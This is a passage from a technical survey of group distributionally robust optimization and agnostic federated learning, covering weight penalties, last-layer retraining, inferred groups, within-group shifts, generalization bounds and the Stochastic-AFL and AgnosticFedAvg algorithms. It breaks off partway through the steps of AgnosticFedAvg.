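For two groups with losses of 0.2 and 1.0, plain group DRO puts all the weight on the second group. The second group gets 83% of the weight with $\alpha=0.5$ and 69% with $\alpha=1$. A very large $\alpha$ gives every group the same weight, which is balanced training. This differs from ERM whenever the groups have different sizes, although Johnny and colleagues equate the large-$\alpha$ limit with ERM.

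Their experiments are weak evidence that the penalty works. They score each diagnosis by F1, which is 1 when a classifier misses no cases and raises no false alarms. For women with squamous cell carcinoma, F1 was 0.53 without the penalty, then 0.33, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.32 as $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 1. A real effect is unlikely to vary this erratically, and the validation set has only 155 scans for all eight groups. More fundamentally, in the equations as printed, the rule that updates the weights contains no penalty, and the penalty in the model's loss depends only on the weights, so its gradient with respect to the model's parameters is zero. Unless the code differs from the equations, $\alpha$ has no effect and the differences between runs are due to chance.

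In *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) put the penalty $\frac{\eta}{2}\lVert q-\frac1m\mathbf 1\rVert^2$ inside the maximisation. If $\bar R$ is the mean of the group losses, the weights are $q_g=\frac1m+(\hat R_g-\bar R)/\eta$, as long as none of these is negative. With the same two losses and $\eta=2$, the weights are 30% and 70%.

The usual way to choose such a setting is to train a network for every candidate value. Shen and colleagues instead solve two linked problems. The inner problem fits the network's last layer to the training data by penalised group DRO. The outer problem adjusts $\eta$ and all the earlier layers to reduce the largest group loss on the validation data. The method thus learns the regularization of the weights from held-out examples.

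### How much depends on the last layer

The earlier layers of such a classifier turn an image into a list of numbers, or features, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of these for each class. A network that fails on waterbirds on land may lack features that describe the bird, or may have them but give too much weight to the background. To tell these cases apart, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues used deep feature reweighting in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They discard the trained last layer, pass held-out images through the rest of the network, and fit a new linear classifier to the resulting features. The held-out set has the same number of images from each group, so background and bird type are uncorrelated in it. They repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

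On Waterbirds, this step raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO with early stopping went from 90.6% to 90%. Across six image and text datasets, no method for protecting small groups beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had new last layers. The best group DRO networks gained nothing from this step, which suggests their last layers were already close to optimal. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mainly by weighting the features better rather than by learning better ones.

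Group DRO networks that had trained for too long did badly on the worst group, but retraining the last layer restored much of the lost accuracy. Long training had apparently shifted weight towards the spurious features while leaving the useful ones intact. If so, early stopping and strong penalties mostly protect the last layer, and retraining that layer achieves the same result with less compute.

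The first of two reasons for caution is pretraining. A ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group with only a new last layer. For a larger network, ConvNext Large, training on Waterbirds raised the figure only from 94% to 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues therefore warn against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning. When they started a ResNet-50 from random parameters instead, it reached only 56%, so the useful features here come largely from ImageNet.

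The other is the held-out data, since deep feature reweighting fits parameters to group-labelled examples that group DRO uses only for choosing settings. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) compares group DRO with a version of deep feature reweighting that draws its balanced set from the training data. The two are about equal on Waterbirds (90.2% for the retrained layer, 90.6% for group DRO), but on CelebA the retrained layer gets 80.7% and group DRO 89.3%. The network has already fitted its training images, so their features are a poor guide to what will work on new ones.

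Some researchers still try to improve the features themselves. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) average the features of each group. Differences between the averages of groups with the same label but different backgrounds define a spurious direction, and differences between those with the same background but different labels define a core direction. They add a term to the worst-group loss that penalises a last layer aligned with the spurious direction and rewards one aligned with the core direction. The term also depends on the features, so it affects how the network learns them as well as the last layer.

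Park and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 78.6% for group DRO, and 91.4% on CelebA, compared with 89.0%. But they took the group DRO figures from an earlier benchmark. Sagawa and colleagues' own tuned version of group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds, so there is no clear gain on that dataset.

### Balanced sampling as a rival

If the problem is mostly weighting, showing the network the same number of examples from each group might be enough. Izmailov and colleagues cite Idrissi and colleagues, who found that cutting every group down to the size of the smallest was a strong baseline. The upweighting results in the previous section gave similar evidence for images.

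Balanced resampling also performs about as well as group DRO in more recent comparisons. In Park and colleagues' table, its worst-group accuracy is 77.7% on Waterbirds and 87.4% on CelebA, within two points of group DRO on both. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) obtained 86.8% with resampling and 86.1% with group DRO on CelebA. On a dataset of 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal, resampling reached 55.4% and group DRO 56.0%, compared with 34.3% for ERM.

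MultiNLI is the exception again. Zhou and colleagues measured 67.0% for resampling, 70.8% for ERM and 77.9% for group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues found a gap of similar size with a different language model, so the gap probably comes from the task. MultiNLI's groups seem to differ more in difficulty than those of the image datasets, and equal sampling cannot adjust for that. When groups are about equally hard once their sizes are equal, group DRO's adaptive weights add little beyond equal sampling.

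### Missing group labels

Most datasets do not have group labels. One family of methods tries to infer the groups from a model's mistakes. Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, trains a first network by ERM, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. The idea is that a network relying on the background will misclassify birds in the wrong surroundings, so its errors can be used in place of labels for the rare groups. The first network must be weak enough to make such errors, because a network that fits every training example makes none on the training set.

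Environment inference, proposed by Creager and colleagues, splits the training set so that the best way to predict the label from a model's features differs as much as possible between the parts. If the model relies on the background to classify birds, for example, a good split separates the images where the background matches the bird from those where it doesn't.

A third option is to label a small sample by hand. The method SSA trains a classifier on that sample to predict the group of every other example, then runs group DRO on the predictions. Jo and colleagues collect worst-group accuracies for several methods:

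| Method | Group information for training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| Just Train Twice | Guessed from errors | 83.8 | 81.5 |
| SSA | Predicted from a small labelled sample | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| Group DRO | True labels | 90.6 | 89.3 |

Inferred groups recover most of the benefit here, and a small labelled sample recovers nearly all of it. But both datasets have one strong, known spurious attribute, which is the easiest case for inferring groups.

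### Groups that mix the wrong examples

A group's average loss can hide a subgroup with a much higher loss. If 90% of a group has a loss of 0.01 and 10% has a loss of 0.91, the average is 0.10, and group DRO may never give the group extra weight. Izmailov and colleagues include a set of chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung. Most of the positive images show a chest drain, which is used to treat the condition. A network can learn to rely on the drain, and putting all patients with a collapsed lung in one group would hide its failures on the untreated ones.

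Zhou and colleagues identify a worse case, in which no choice of group weights can remove the spurious correlation. Suppose that an attribute $S$ takes the values 0 and 1 equally often in each of two groups, and that the share of examples with label 1 is as follows:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $S=0$ | 50% | 0% |
| $S=1$ | 100% | 50% |

If group 1 has weight $q$ and group 2 has weight $1-q$, label 1 has a share of $0.5q$ among the mixture's examples with $S=0$ and $0.5+0.5q$ among those with $S=1$. The difference is 0.5 for every $q$. Raising the weight of group 2 adds equal numbers of examples with $S=1$ and label 0, which weaken the correlation, and examples with $S=0$ and label 0, which strengthen it.

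They built such a partition of CelebA. One group contains no blond men, and its women are half blond and half dark-haired. The other contains all 1,387 blond men, as many dark-haired men, and 48,749 dark-haired women. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy, measured on the four original groups, dropped from 86.1% to 42.9%, barely above ERM's 40.1%, and resampling's accuracy dropped just as far.

That partition is contrived, but the tweets provide a natural one. Their clean groups combine each tweet's label with its author's dialect, as predicted by another classifier. When Zhou and colleagues grouped the tweets by dialect alone, group DRO's score fell from 56.0% to 35.2%. With eight groups made by automatically clustering the text, it scored 32.8%, slightly below ERM.

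Their condition for a usable partition is that some mixture of the groups is free of the spurious correlation. This explains why Sagawa and colleagues' 64 groups, built around lipstick instead of gender, still worked fairly well. Dividing the data finely allows many mixtures, and merging groups reduces that number. But finer groups are also smaller, and networks memorise small groups, so choosing a partition means balancing the risk of hiding a subgroup against the risk of overfitting it.

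Zhou and colleagues propose keeping the groups but also letting weights vary within them. In each group, the examples with the highest losses get extra weight up to a cap, and a smaller fraction of examples qualifies in larger groups. This method reached 82.9% worst-group accuracy on the contrived partition of CelebA. On the tweets grouped by dialect, it reached 48.4%, while average accuracy fell from about 80% to 72%. They still selected models by accuracy on the correct groups of the validation set, so the method can work with bad groups in training but needs correct ones for validation.

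### Shifts inside a group

Group DRO's guarantee holds only if each group has the same distribution at test time as in training. That is a strong assumption for a group of 56 images. Jo and colleagues tested it by making only the smallest group in each of three datasets differ between training and test. In CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wear glasses, but all of those in the test set do. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl in the training set and seabirds in the test set. In a version of Colored MNIST, the smallest group's digits are rotated 90 degrees in the test set.

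Their own method, hierarchical DRO, enlarges the uncertainty set. The proportions of the groups may change freely, as before, and each group's distribution may also move by a limited distance $\varepsilon_g$. Jo and colleagues measure this distance between features and not between pixels, so that it corresponds roughly to a difference in content. For each training example, the algorithm does the following:

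1. Compute the example's features, the input to the last layer.
2. Move them one step in the direction that raises the loss, but no further than $\varepsilon_g$ from where they started.
3. Use the loss at the new point to update the group's weight and then the network.

The distance is $\varepsilon_g=\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so waterbirds on land may move about eight times as far as landbirds on land. A method that only reweights examples could not do this, because changing the weights on men without glasses does not add a man with glasses to the data.

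| Dataset | Group DRO, original | Group DRO, shifted | Hierarchical DRO, original | Hierarchical DRO, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 73.1 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds | 94.1 | 91.7 | 95.1 | 93.7 |
| CelebA | 89.3 | 59.8 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

These are worst-group accuracies in percent, and the original Waterbirds figures use corrected species labels. On the uncorrected dataset, group DRO seemed to do better after the shift than before it, because mislabelled landbirds had been lowering its original score. On CelebA, glasses lowered group DRO's accuracy by almost 30 points and the hierarchical method's by 18, so the hierarchical method reduces the drop but doesn't come close to removing it.

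Shen and colleagues extended their learned regularization to this problem by also using the validation data to choose the distances $\varepsilon_g$. On the shifted CelebA, their worst-group accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 72.4% for hierarchical DRO and 59.2% for group DRO. On a version of CivilComments in which toxic comments about Black people also mention white people at test time but not in training, the accuracies were 57.4%, 40.8% and 34.8%, in the same order.

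Most of that improvement probably comes from the outer problem, which trains the earlier layers on validation data that the competing methods use only for tuning. Guarding against shifts inside groups is not the main source, because the method still reached 77.0% on CelebA and 57.9% on the comments with every $\varepsilon_g$ fixed at zero. On Colored MNIST the validation digits are rotated too, so the method learns directly from examples of the shift. Average accuracy on the comments also fell, from 87.8% with group DRO to 78.5%. Choosing a single $\varepsilon$ by trial and error gave 82.5% on CelebA, practically the same as learning the distances, so the advantage of learning them is convenience.

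Existing methods that infer groups also do poorly on the same shifted datasets. Shen and colleagues gave several methods group labels for only 15% of the CelebA validation images and 3% of the validation comments. SSA, which had matched group DRO on the ordinary CelebA, scored 58.6% on the shifted one. On the comments it scored 27.4%, below ERM's 36.8%, and three of the other four existing methods also scored below ERM. A version of the learned method that infers the groups scored 76.7% on the shifted CelebA and 68.2% on the comments.

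### Too few examples to choose a model

Every remedy so far has settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty, when to stop training, the constant $C$ or the distance $\varepsilon$. Researchers usually pick the values that give the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires enough validation examples from the worst group.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested ways to correct ResNet-18 networks trained by ERM from random parameters, without the pretraining that supplies most of the useful features on Waterbirds. They tried group DRO, deep feature reweighting and three methods that use explanations of a network's decisions. Most of their datasets have 800 training and 200 validation images, and the smallest group makes up 1% of each, or eight training images and two validation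 images. Deep feature reweighting trains a new last layer on a balanced set, which can then contain only 32 training images.

The explanation-based methods generally did better, and the most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation. It edits images until the network changes its prediction, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image is added to the training set with its old label, which gives the rare groups more examples. The comparison is not quite even, because the teacher, a human expert or an unbiased model, supplies knowledge that group DRO does not use. Bender is also one of the inventors of counterfactual knowledge distillation. In addition, Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to networks that were already biased, whereas it is normally used from the start of training.

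Their findings about labels and validation matter more for group DRO. To replace hand-labelled groups, they used a tool that clusters images by the parts that drive the network's predictions. It had trouble with complex attributes and with very small groups, where someone would most need it. They also found that the validation data had too few rare examples to choose settings reliably.

In Johnny and colleagues' other task, detecting COVID-19 in scans from four hospitals, every method had an F1 score near zero for COVID-19 at one hospital. They attribute this to differences in equipment, but their validation set has no COVID-19 cases from that hospital, so no classifier could have scored above zero.

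Two validation images from the worst group are little help in comparing networks, because accuracy on them can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose that one network classifies 80% of the worst group correctly and another 60%, and that their errors are independent. The worse network will then score at least as high as the better one on two images 54% of the time.

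## Clients as groups: agnostic federated learning

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. In federated learning, the data is already divided among clients, and *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) uses this division to define a worst-case objective. The paper appeared in the same year as Sagawa and colleagues' work on group DRO.

### A test distribution that nobody chose

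With $m$ clients, of which client $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ examples, federated averaging aims for low risk on the pooled distribution $\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}P_k$. This is the right target if the model's future inputs come from the clients in the same proportions, but Mohri and colleagues point out that nothing ensures they will. Whether a phone takes part in training depends on things like whether it is charging and online, which can also affect how many examples it supplies. The weights therefore reflect how the data were collected rather than a decision about whom the model should serve.

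Their example has two kinds of phone, one of them expensive. Technical users make up 70% of the owners of the expensive kind and 5% of the owners of the other. If 90% of the training data comes from expensive phones but 90% of the phones in use are the other kind, technical users supply 63.5% of the training data but make up only 11.5% of the people the model serves.

The real weights may differ from the shares $n_k/n$. In *FedeRage*, Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026) prove that a server that takes a plain average of whatever updates reach it minimises a loss weighted by each client's probability of taking part, which the server has no access to. In their example, three clients take part with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.05, so each of the first three counts six times as much as each of the other two.

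### The agnostic loss

Agnostic federated learning (AFL) replaces the pooled distribution with a set $\Lambda$ of mixtures that might occur, and minimises the risk on the worst of them:

$$R_\Lambda(\theta)=\max_{q\in\Lambda}\sum_{k=1}^m q_kR_k(\theta)$$

Mohri and colleagues call this the agnostic loss because the method does not assume that the true mixture is known. If $\Lambda$ contains every mixture, the worst one puts all its weight on a single client, so the objective is the same as in group DRO. If $\Lambda$ contains only the sample proportions, AFL is ordinary pooled training.

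Sets between these extremes can express partial knowledge. Suppose a model has a risk of 0.2 at one hospital and 0.6 at another, and the second will supply between 10% and 40% of future patients. The agnostic loss is then 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.36, compared with 0.6 if any mixture is possible. Oren and colleagues cap each topic's share in a similar way. Someone who considers some mixtures more likely than others can also add the logarithm of each mixture's prior probability inside the maximum, so that unlikely mixtures count for less.

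In practice, AFL differs from group DRO mainly in where the data sits. Group DRO normally runs on one machine that can draw an example from any group at any time. In AFL, the examples stay with the clients, and the server works with the losses and gradients the clients compute. As Rahimi and Kalogerias note, the server must be able to call on every client and weight it individually, which is realistic only in cross-silo networks.

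AFL also lets the model use the client's identity as an input if it will be known at test time, whereas Sagawa and colleagues assume that the group is hidden then. Each client can blend the shared model's predictions with those of a model trained on its own data.

### Two clients, one input

A small example shows that pooling can be the wrong choice even with unlimited data. Every example has the same input, so a model can only output one number, the probability $p$ that the label is 1. Client 1's label is always 1. Client 2's label is 1 half the time and 0 half the time. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label:

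$$R_1=\log\frac1p,\qquad R_2=\frac12\log\frac1p+\frac12\log\frac1{1-p}$$

If the clients have equally many examples, three quarters of the pooled labels are 1, so the pooled loss is lowest at $p=3/4$. Client 2's loss is lowest at $p=1/2$, where it equals $\log 2$, so no model can have a worst-client loss below $\log 2$. Client 1's loss at $p=1/2$ is also $\log 2$, so $p=1/2$ minimizes the worst-client loss.

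| Model | $p$ | Loss on client 1 | Loss on client 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Minimax | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The pooled model's worst loss is $\log(4/\sqrt3)\approx0.84$, about 0.14 above the minimax value. These losses are computed from the true distributions, not samples, so collecting more data in the same proportions does not close the gap. The gap depends on the clients' shares of the data. If client 2 had 5%, the pooled model would output 0.975 and its loss on client 2 would be 1.86.

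The example is less persuasive if models are judged by accuracy. A model that always predicts label 1 is right on all of client 1's examples and half of client 2's, and no model can do better on client 2 because its labels are coin flips. The minimax model corrects the pooled model's overconfidence about client 2, but discards all information about client 1's labels.

### Skewness and the generalization bound

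Sagawa and colleagues' convergence guarantee assumes a fresh example at every step. Mohri and colleagues instead start from a fixed sample at each client and ask how far the training loss on a mixture can be from the true risk.

Let all losses lie between 0 and $B$. Replacing one of client $k$'s examples changes the weighted training loss $\sum_kq_k\hat R_k$ by at most $q_kB/n_k$. This is large when a client has a high weight and few examples. Squaring these changes and adding them up over all $n$ examples gives $B^2\sum_kq_k^2/n_k$, which controls how much the training loss can vary by chance. The skewness of a mixture is this sum multiplied by $n/B^2$:

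$$s(q)=n\sum_k\frac{q_k^2}{n_k}=1+\sum_k\frac{(q_k-n_k/n)^2}{n_k/n}$$

The sum on the right is the chi-squared distance between the mixture and the sample proportions, so skewness is 1 when the two are equal and increases with that distance.

Write $R_q$ for the risk on mixture $q$ and $\hat R_q$ for the corresponding training loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every $\theta$ and every $q$ in $\Lambda$ at once:

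$$R_q(\theta)\le\hat R_q(\theta)+2\,\mathfrak R(q)+B\varepsilon+B\sqrt{\frac{s(q)}{2n}\log\frac{|\Lambda_\varepsilon|}{\delta}}$$

Here $\mathfrak R(q)$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class of models can fit random noise on the weighted examples. $\Lambda_\varepsilon$ is a finite set of mixtures such that every allowed mixture is within $\varepsilon$ of one in the set. For losses that take only two values, $\mathfrak R(q)$ is at most of order $\sqrt{s(q)\,d/n}$ up to a logarithmic factor, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is.

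Both main terms thus depend on the data through $n/s(q)$, which acts as an effective sample size. One of Mohri and colleagues' datasets, described below, has 32,561 census records, of which 413 are for people with doctorates. Treating doctorates and everyone else as two clients gives these values:

| Mixture | Skewness | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Sample proportions | 1 | 32,561 |
| Half doctorates, half others | 20 | 1,631 |
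| Doctorates only | 79 | 413 |

When all the weight is on one client, the effective sample size is that client's $n_k$, so the error terms shrink like $1/\sqrt{n_k}$. Sagawa and colleagues use the same rate in their adjustment for group size. Mohri and colleagues give the largest skewness over all mixtures as $1/n_k$, where $k$ is the smallest client, but their definition gives $n/n_k$.

This is why the bound weakens when there are many small clients. Ten thousand phones with 100 examples each hold a million examples together, but if any mixture is possible, the bound is no better than for a model trained on 100. The grid $\Lambda_\varepsilon$ can also grow exponentially with the number of clients. For the case where every mixture is allowed, Mohri and colleagues give an alternative bound that replaces the size of the grid with the number of clients. It still depends on each client's sample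 size, and neither bound is always tighter.

The test distribution may also lie outside $\Lambda$, for example because a new kind of client has joined. The bound then needs an extra term, $B$ times the distance from the test distribution to the nearest allowed mixture. For a client very unlike the existing ones, this term can be as large as the loss, so the guarantee is of little use for domain generalization.

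### Is the cost avoidable?

Later theorists have asked how much of this pessimism is inherent in the problem. They treat AFL, group DRO and related methods as cases of multi-distribution learning, in which one learner must do well on $m$ distributions. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (2023) states that when the samples are already collected, as in AFL, a learner needs on the order of $dm/\varepsilon^2$ examples in total, where $\varepsilon$ is now the allowed error. The paper contrasts this with a learner that can decide during training which distribution to sample next.

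Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, prove that such a learner needs only about $(d+m)/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with $d=1{,}000$, $m=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the total falls from 40 million to 440,000. Their algorithm returns a randomised model, which picks one of several classifiers at random for each prediction. They also show that a learner restricted to a single fixed classifier from the class, such as a server that wants to send one ordinary model to every client, can still need $dm/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

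Learning a single distribution takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ examples, instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, if the labels are only moderately noisy. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, show that this advantage largely disappears with several distributions. A learner that does well on all of them must in effect be able to check its error on each, and telling an error rate of 25% from one of 25% plus $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples. The total number of examples therefore still contains a term of order $m/\varepsilon^2$, unless learning every distribution separately takes fewer.

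### Penalising skewed mixtures

The bound suggests limiting $\Lambda$ to mixtures whose skewness is not too high. Mohri and colleagues turn this limit into a penalty, with strength $\mu$, alongside the usual penalty on large parameters:

$$\min_\theta\max_q\Big\{\sum_kq_k\hat R_k(\theta)+\gamma\lVert\theta\rVert-\mu\sum_k\frac{(q_k-n_k/n)^2}{n_k/n}\Big\}$$

If every mixture is allowed and $\bar R$ is the pooled average loss, the worst weights are

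$$q_k=\frac{n_k}{n}\Big(1+\frac{\hat R_k-\bar R}{2\mu}\Big)$$

as long as none of these is negative. Suppose that client 1 has 95% of the data and a loss of 0.2, while client 2 has 5% and a loss of 1.0. Client 2 gets 7% of the weight with $\mu=1$, 24% with $\mu=0.1$ and all of it with $\mu=0.02$. The penalties in the previous section pulled the weights towards equality, but this one pulls them towards the sample proportions, so a very large $\mu$ gives ordinary pooled training. Substituting the weights back into the objective shows that the model minimises $\bar R$ plus $1/(4\mu)$ times the variance of the client losses.

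That is the formula in the preprint. In the published conference version, Mohri and colleagues print the penalty with a plus sign, which favours mixtures far from the sample proportions. The minus sign fits both the limit on skewness and their algorithm, whose convergence proof relies on the maximisation over $q$ being concave. With a plus sign, it would no longer be concave. A plus sign can still be defended, since the bound adds a larger error term for more skewed mixtures, and it would give small clients extra protection, much like Sagawa and colleagues' size adjustment.

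### Grouping clients into clusters

A penalty reduces the influence of small clients, which partly defeats the purpose of protecting them. Mohri and colleagues also advise pooling similar clients and treating each cluster as one client in the objective. A good cluster has plenty of examples and is fairly homogeneous. An algorithm can find clusters from the similarity of the clients' data, or an expert can define them. For a phone keyboard, Mohri and colleagues suggest clustering by the user's native language or by the app in which the text was typed.

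*Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (Ro, Chen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of defining clusters. One assigns each client to a single cluster, such as a region. The other divides the data by type, such as messages, emails and documents, so one phone may contribute to several clusters. Either way, each client's distribution is a mixture of the cluster distributions, so the worst client's risk cannot exceed the worst cluster's.

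Using clusters rather than single clients as groups can greatly increase the sample size per group. Ro and colleagues use posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, with 136 million sentences from 342,000 training clients, or about 400 sentences per client. They divide the text into questions and answers, and the smaller cluster has 57.8 million sentences.

The guarantee for individual clients holds only if they are such mixtures. Otherwise the model can perform badly on one client even if it performs well on average across that client's cluster, just as it can perform badly on a subgroup even if it performs well on average across the group.

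### Stochastic-AFL

Mohri and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the learner chooses $\theta$ to lower the loss and an opponent chooses $q$ to raise it. Their algorithm, Stochastic-AFL, repeats three operations:

1. Estimate the gradient of $\sum_kq_k\hat R_k(\theta)$ with respect to $\theta$ and with respect to $q$.
2. Move $\theta$ a step against its gradient and, if it has left the allowed parameters, replace it with the nearest allowed point.
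3. Move $q$ a step along its gradient and replace the result with the nearest point in $\Lambda$.

After $T$ rounds, it returns the average of all the parameter vectors.

The gradient with respect to $q_k$ is client $k$'s loss, so the third operation adds a multiple of each client's loss to its weight. With two clients at weights of 0.5, losses of 0.2 and 1.0 and a step size of 0.5, the addition gives 0.6 and 1.0. The nearest weights that sum to one are 0.3 and 0.7. Group DRO's multiplicative update gave 0.40 and 0.60 for the same numbers. If the losses stayed the same, the next AFL updates would give 0.1 and 0.9, then 0 and 1. A client can therefore lose all its weight, which never happens under group DRO's update. It regains weight if its loss becomes the larger one.

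The algorithm estimates the gradient for $q$ from one example of a uniformly drawn client to save compute, as group DRO does with groups. The variance of this estimate can reach $m^2B^2$. Using one example from every client reduces it by a factor of $m$.

There are two estimators for the gradient with respect to $\theta$:

- The per-domain estimator draws one example from every client and adds up their gradients, each multiplied by $q_k$. It needs $m$ gradient computations.
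- The weighted estimator draws a client with probability $q_k$, then one of its examples, and uses that gradient as it is. It needs one computation.

For a fair comparison, the weighted estimator should average $m$ independent draws. Let $\sigma_I^2$ bound the variance of gradients within a client, and let $\sigma_O^2$ bound the variance between clients' average gradients. The variances are then at most

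$$\text{per-domain: }\;\sigma_I^2\sum_kq_k^2\qquad\qquad\text{weighted: }\;\frac{\sigma_I^2+\sigma_O^2}{m}$$

With equal weights, $\sum_kq_k^2=1/m$ and the per-domain estimator has the smaller bound, because it doesn't choose clients at random. With nearly all the weight on one client, $\sum_kq_k^2$ is close to 1 and most of the per-domain estimator's work goes to clients with very little weight. The weighted estimator is then better if the clients' gradients are similar.

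For convex losses, Mohri and colleagues prove that the expected worst-mixture training loss approaches its minimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, as in group DRO. Bounding the true risk requires combining this result with the generalization bound. The published version extends the algorithm to other measures of distance for finding the nearest point, which allows multiplicative updates.

### Three experiments

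Mohri and colleagues tested AFL on public datasets, using two or three parts of the data to represent clients. They allowed every mixture and used the per-domain estimator.

A logistic regression predicts whether a person in Adult, the census dataset mentioned above, earns more than $50,000. The table gives test accuracies in percent, averaged over 50 runs.

| Trained on | All people | Doctorates | Others |
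|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates only | 53.4 | 73.6 | 53.1 |
| Others only | 82.2 | 69.5 | 82.3 |
| Pooled data | 82.1 | 69.6 | 82.2 |
| AFL | 80.1 | 71.5 | 80.2 |

AFL raised accuracy for people with doctorates by 1.9 points, about half the gain from training on them alone, but lowered overall accuracy by 2.0 points. Because doctorates are rare, this means that for every 10,000 people, AFL made roughly two more correct predictions for those with doctorates and 200 fewer for everyone else.

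In their second experiment, Mohri and colleagues used the three hardest of the ten categories in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and treated shirts, pullovers and T-shirts as one client each. AFL raised accuracy on shirts, the worst category, from 71.2% to 74.5%. Accuracy on T-shirts fell from 86.2% to 84.9%, and pullovers hardly changed. The average rose from 81.8% to 82.3%, which they present as a sign that AFL can also generalize better.

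*Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (Li, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2019) repeated both experiments with its own implementation of AFL, which updates every client in each round. It used a smaller sample of Fashion-MNIST and averaged its results over five runs.

| Dataset | Experiment by | Pooled, average | Pooled, worst | AFL, average | AFL, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Mohri and colleagues | 82.1 | 69.6 | 80.1 | 71.5 |
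| | Li and colleagues | 83.2 | 69.9 | 82.5 | 73.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mohri and colleagues | 81.8 | 71.2 | 82.3 | 74.5 |
| | Li and colleagues | 78.8 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 71.4 |

The worst client improved by 1.9 to 5.4 points in all four comparisons. The higher average on Fashion-MNIST did not recur, so it is not dependable.

The third experiment simulates a phone keyboard used for both chats and longer writing. One client has about 300,000 sentences of film dialogue, and the other has about 50,000 longer sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of edited text. Mohri and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next word and measured its perplexity (lower is better).

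| Trained on | Pooled data | Documents | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 415.0 | 84.0 | 615.8 |
| Conversation only | 109.0 | 1,138.8 | 61.0 |
| Pooled data | 68.2 | 97.0 | 62.5 |
| AFL | 80.0 | 86.3 | 78.5 |

On documents, AFL came close to the model trained on documents alone, and it still handled conversation tolerably, which that model could not do at all. But the average loss per word (the natural log of perplexity) rose about twice as much on conversation as it fell on documents.

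These experiments support the claim that AFL helps the worst client, but they used only two or three clients with known identities, which is the easiest case for the method. They did not test it with many small clients, where the theory predicts problems.

### Good-intent fairness

The clients in AFL can be categories of people, such as genders or races, instead of devices. Minimising the worst loss then becomes a fairness criterion, which Mohri and colleagues call good-intent fairness. They connect it with John Rawls's maximin principle, which judges an arrangement by how its worst-off members fare. *Cost-Free Personalization via Information-Geometric Projection in Bayesian Federated Learning* (2025) contrasts this egalitarian aim with a utilitarian one, and notes that researchers usually test it by measuring accuracy on the worst 10% of clients.

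Mohri and colleagues separate two sources of unfairness. The training procedure can be biased, as when an image classifier is trained mostly on pictures of some races and fits those at the expense of others. AFL addresses this because a category's size no longer determines its weight. The training data can also be biased, and they state that AFL does not correct this. For example, employers may have paid the women in a salary dataset less than equally qualified men. A model that accurately predicts those lower salaries has a low loss on women, so the objective does not penalize it for reproducing the disparity.

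They also say that the method does not harm other categories unless this helps the worst-off one. The objective does not guarantee this, because it gives the same score to a model with losses of 0.7 and 0.2 on two categories as to one with losses of 0.7 and 0.6, even though the second model does worse on one category and no better on the other.

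## Worst-client training across many devices

Stochastic-AFL takes one step on the shared model per round, which suits training across a handful of institutions. Ro and colleagues estimate that a direct implementation on phones would take a few hundred thousand rounds. Their largest experiment ran for 3,000 rounds with 500 phones per round and involved about 1.5 million phones, so a typical phone took part once. The server therefore lacks a recent loss for almost every phone, which it would need to set that phone's weight. Longer training on each phone reduces the number of rounds needed but lets the phones' models drift apart. A phone with a few hundred sentences also gives only a rough estimate of its loss.

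### AgnosticFedAvg step by step

Ro and colleagues' algorithm, AgnosticFedAvg, gives a weight $q_g$ to each of $m$ clusters, such as regions or types of text, instead of to each phone. The server also tracks $\bar N_g$, the number of examples from cluster $g$ in an average recent round. Each round has five steps:

1. The server picks phones at random and sends them the parameters $\theta$ and a scale $\alpha_g=q_g/\bar N_g$ for each cluster.
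2. Each phone $k$ counts its examples in each cluster, $n_{k,g}$, and adds up the received model's losses on them, $L_{k,g}$.
3. The phone trains the model on its own data, weighting each example by the scale of its cluster.
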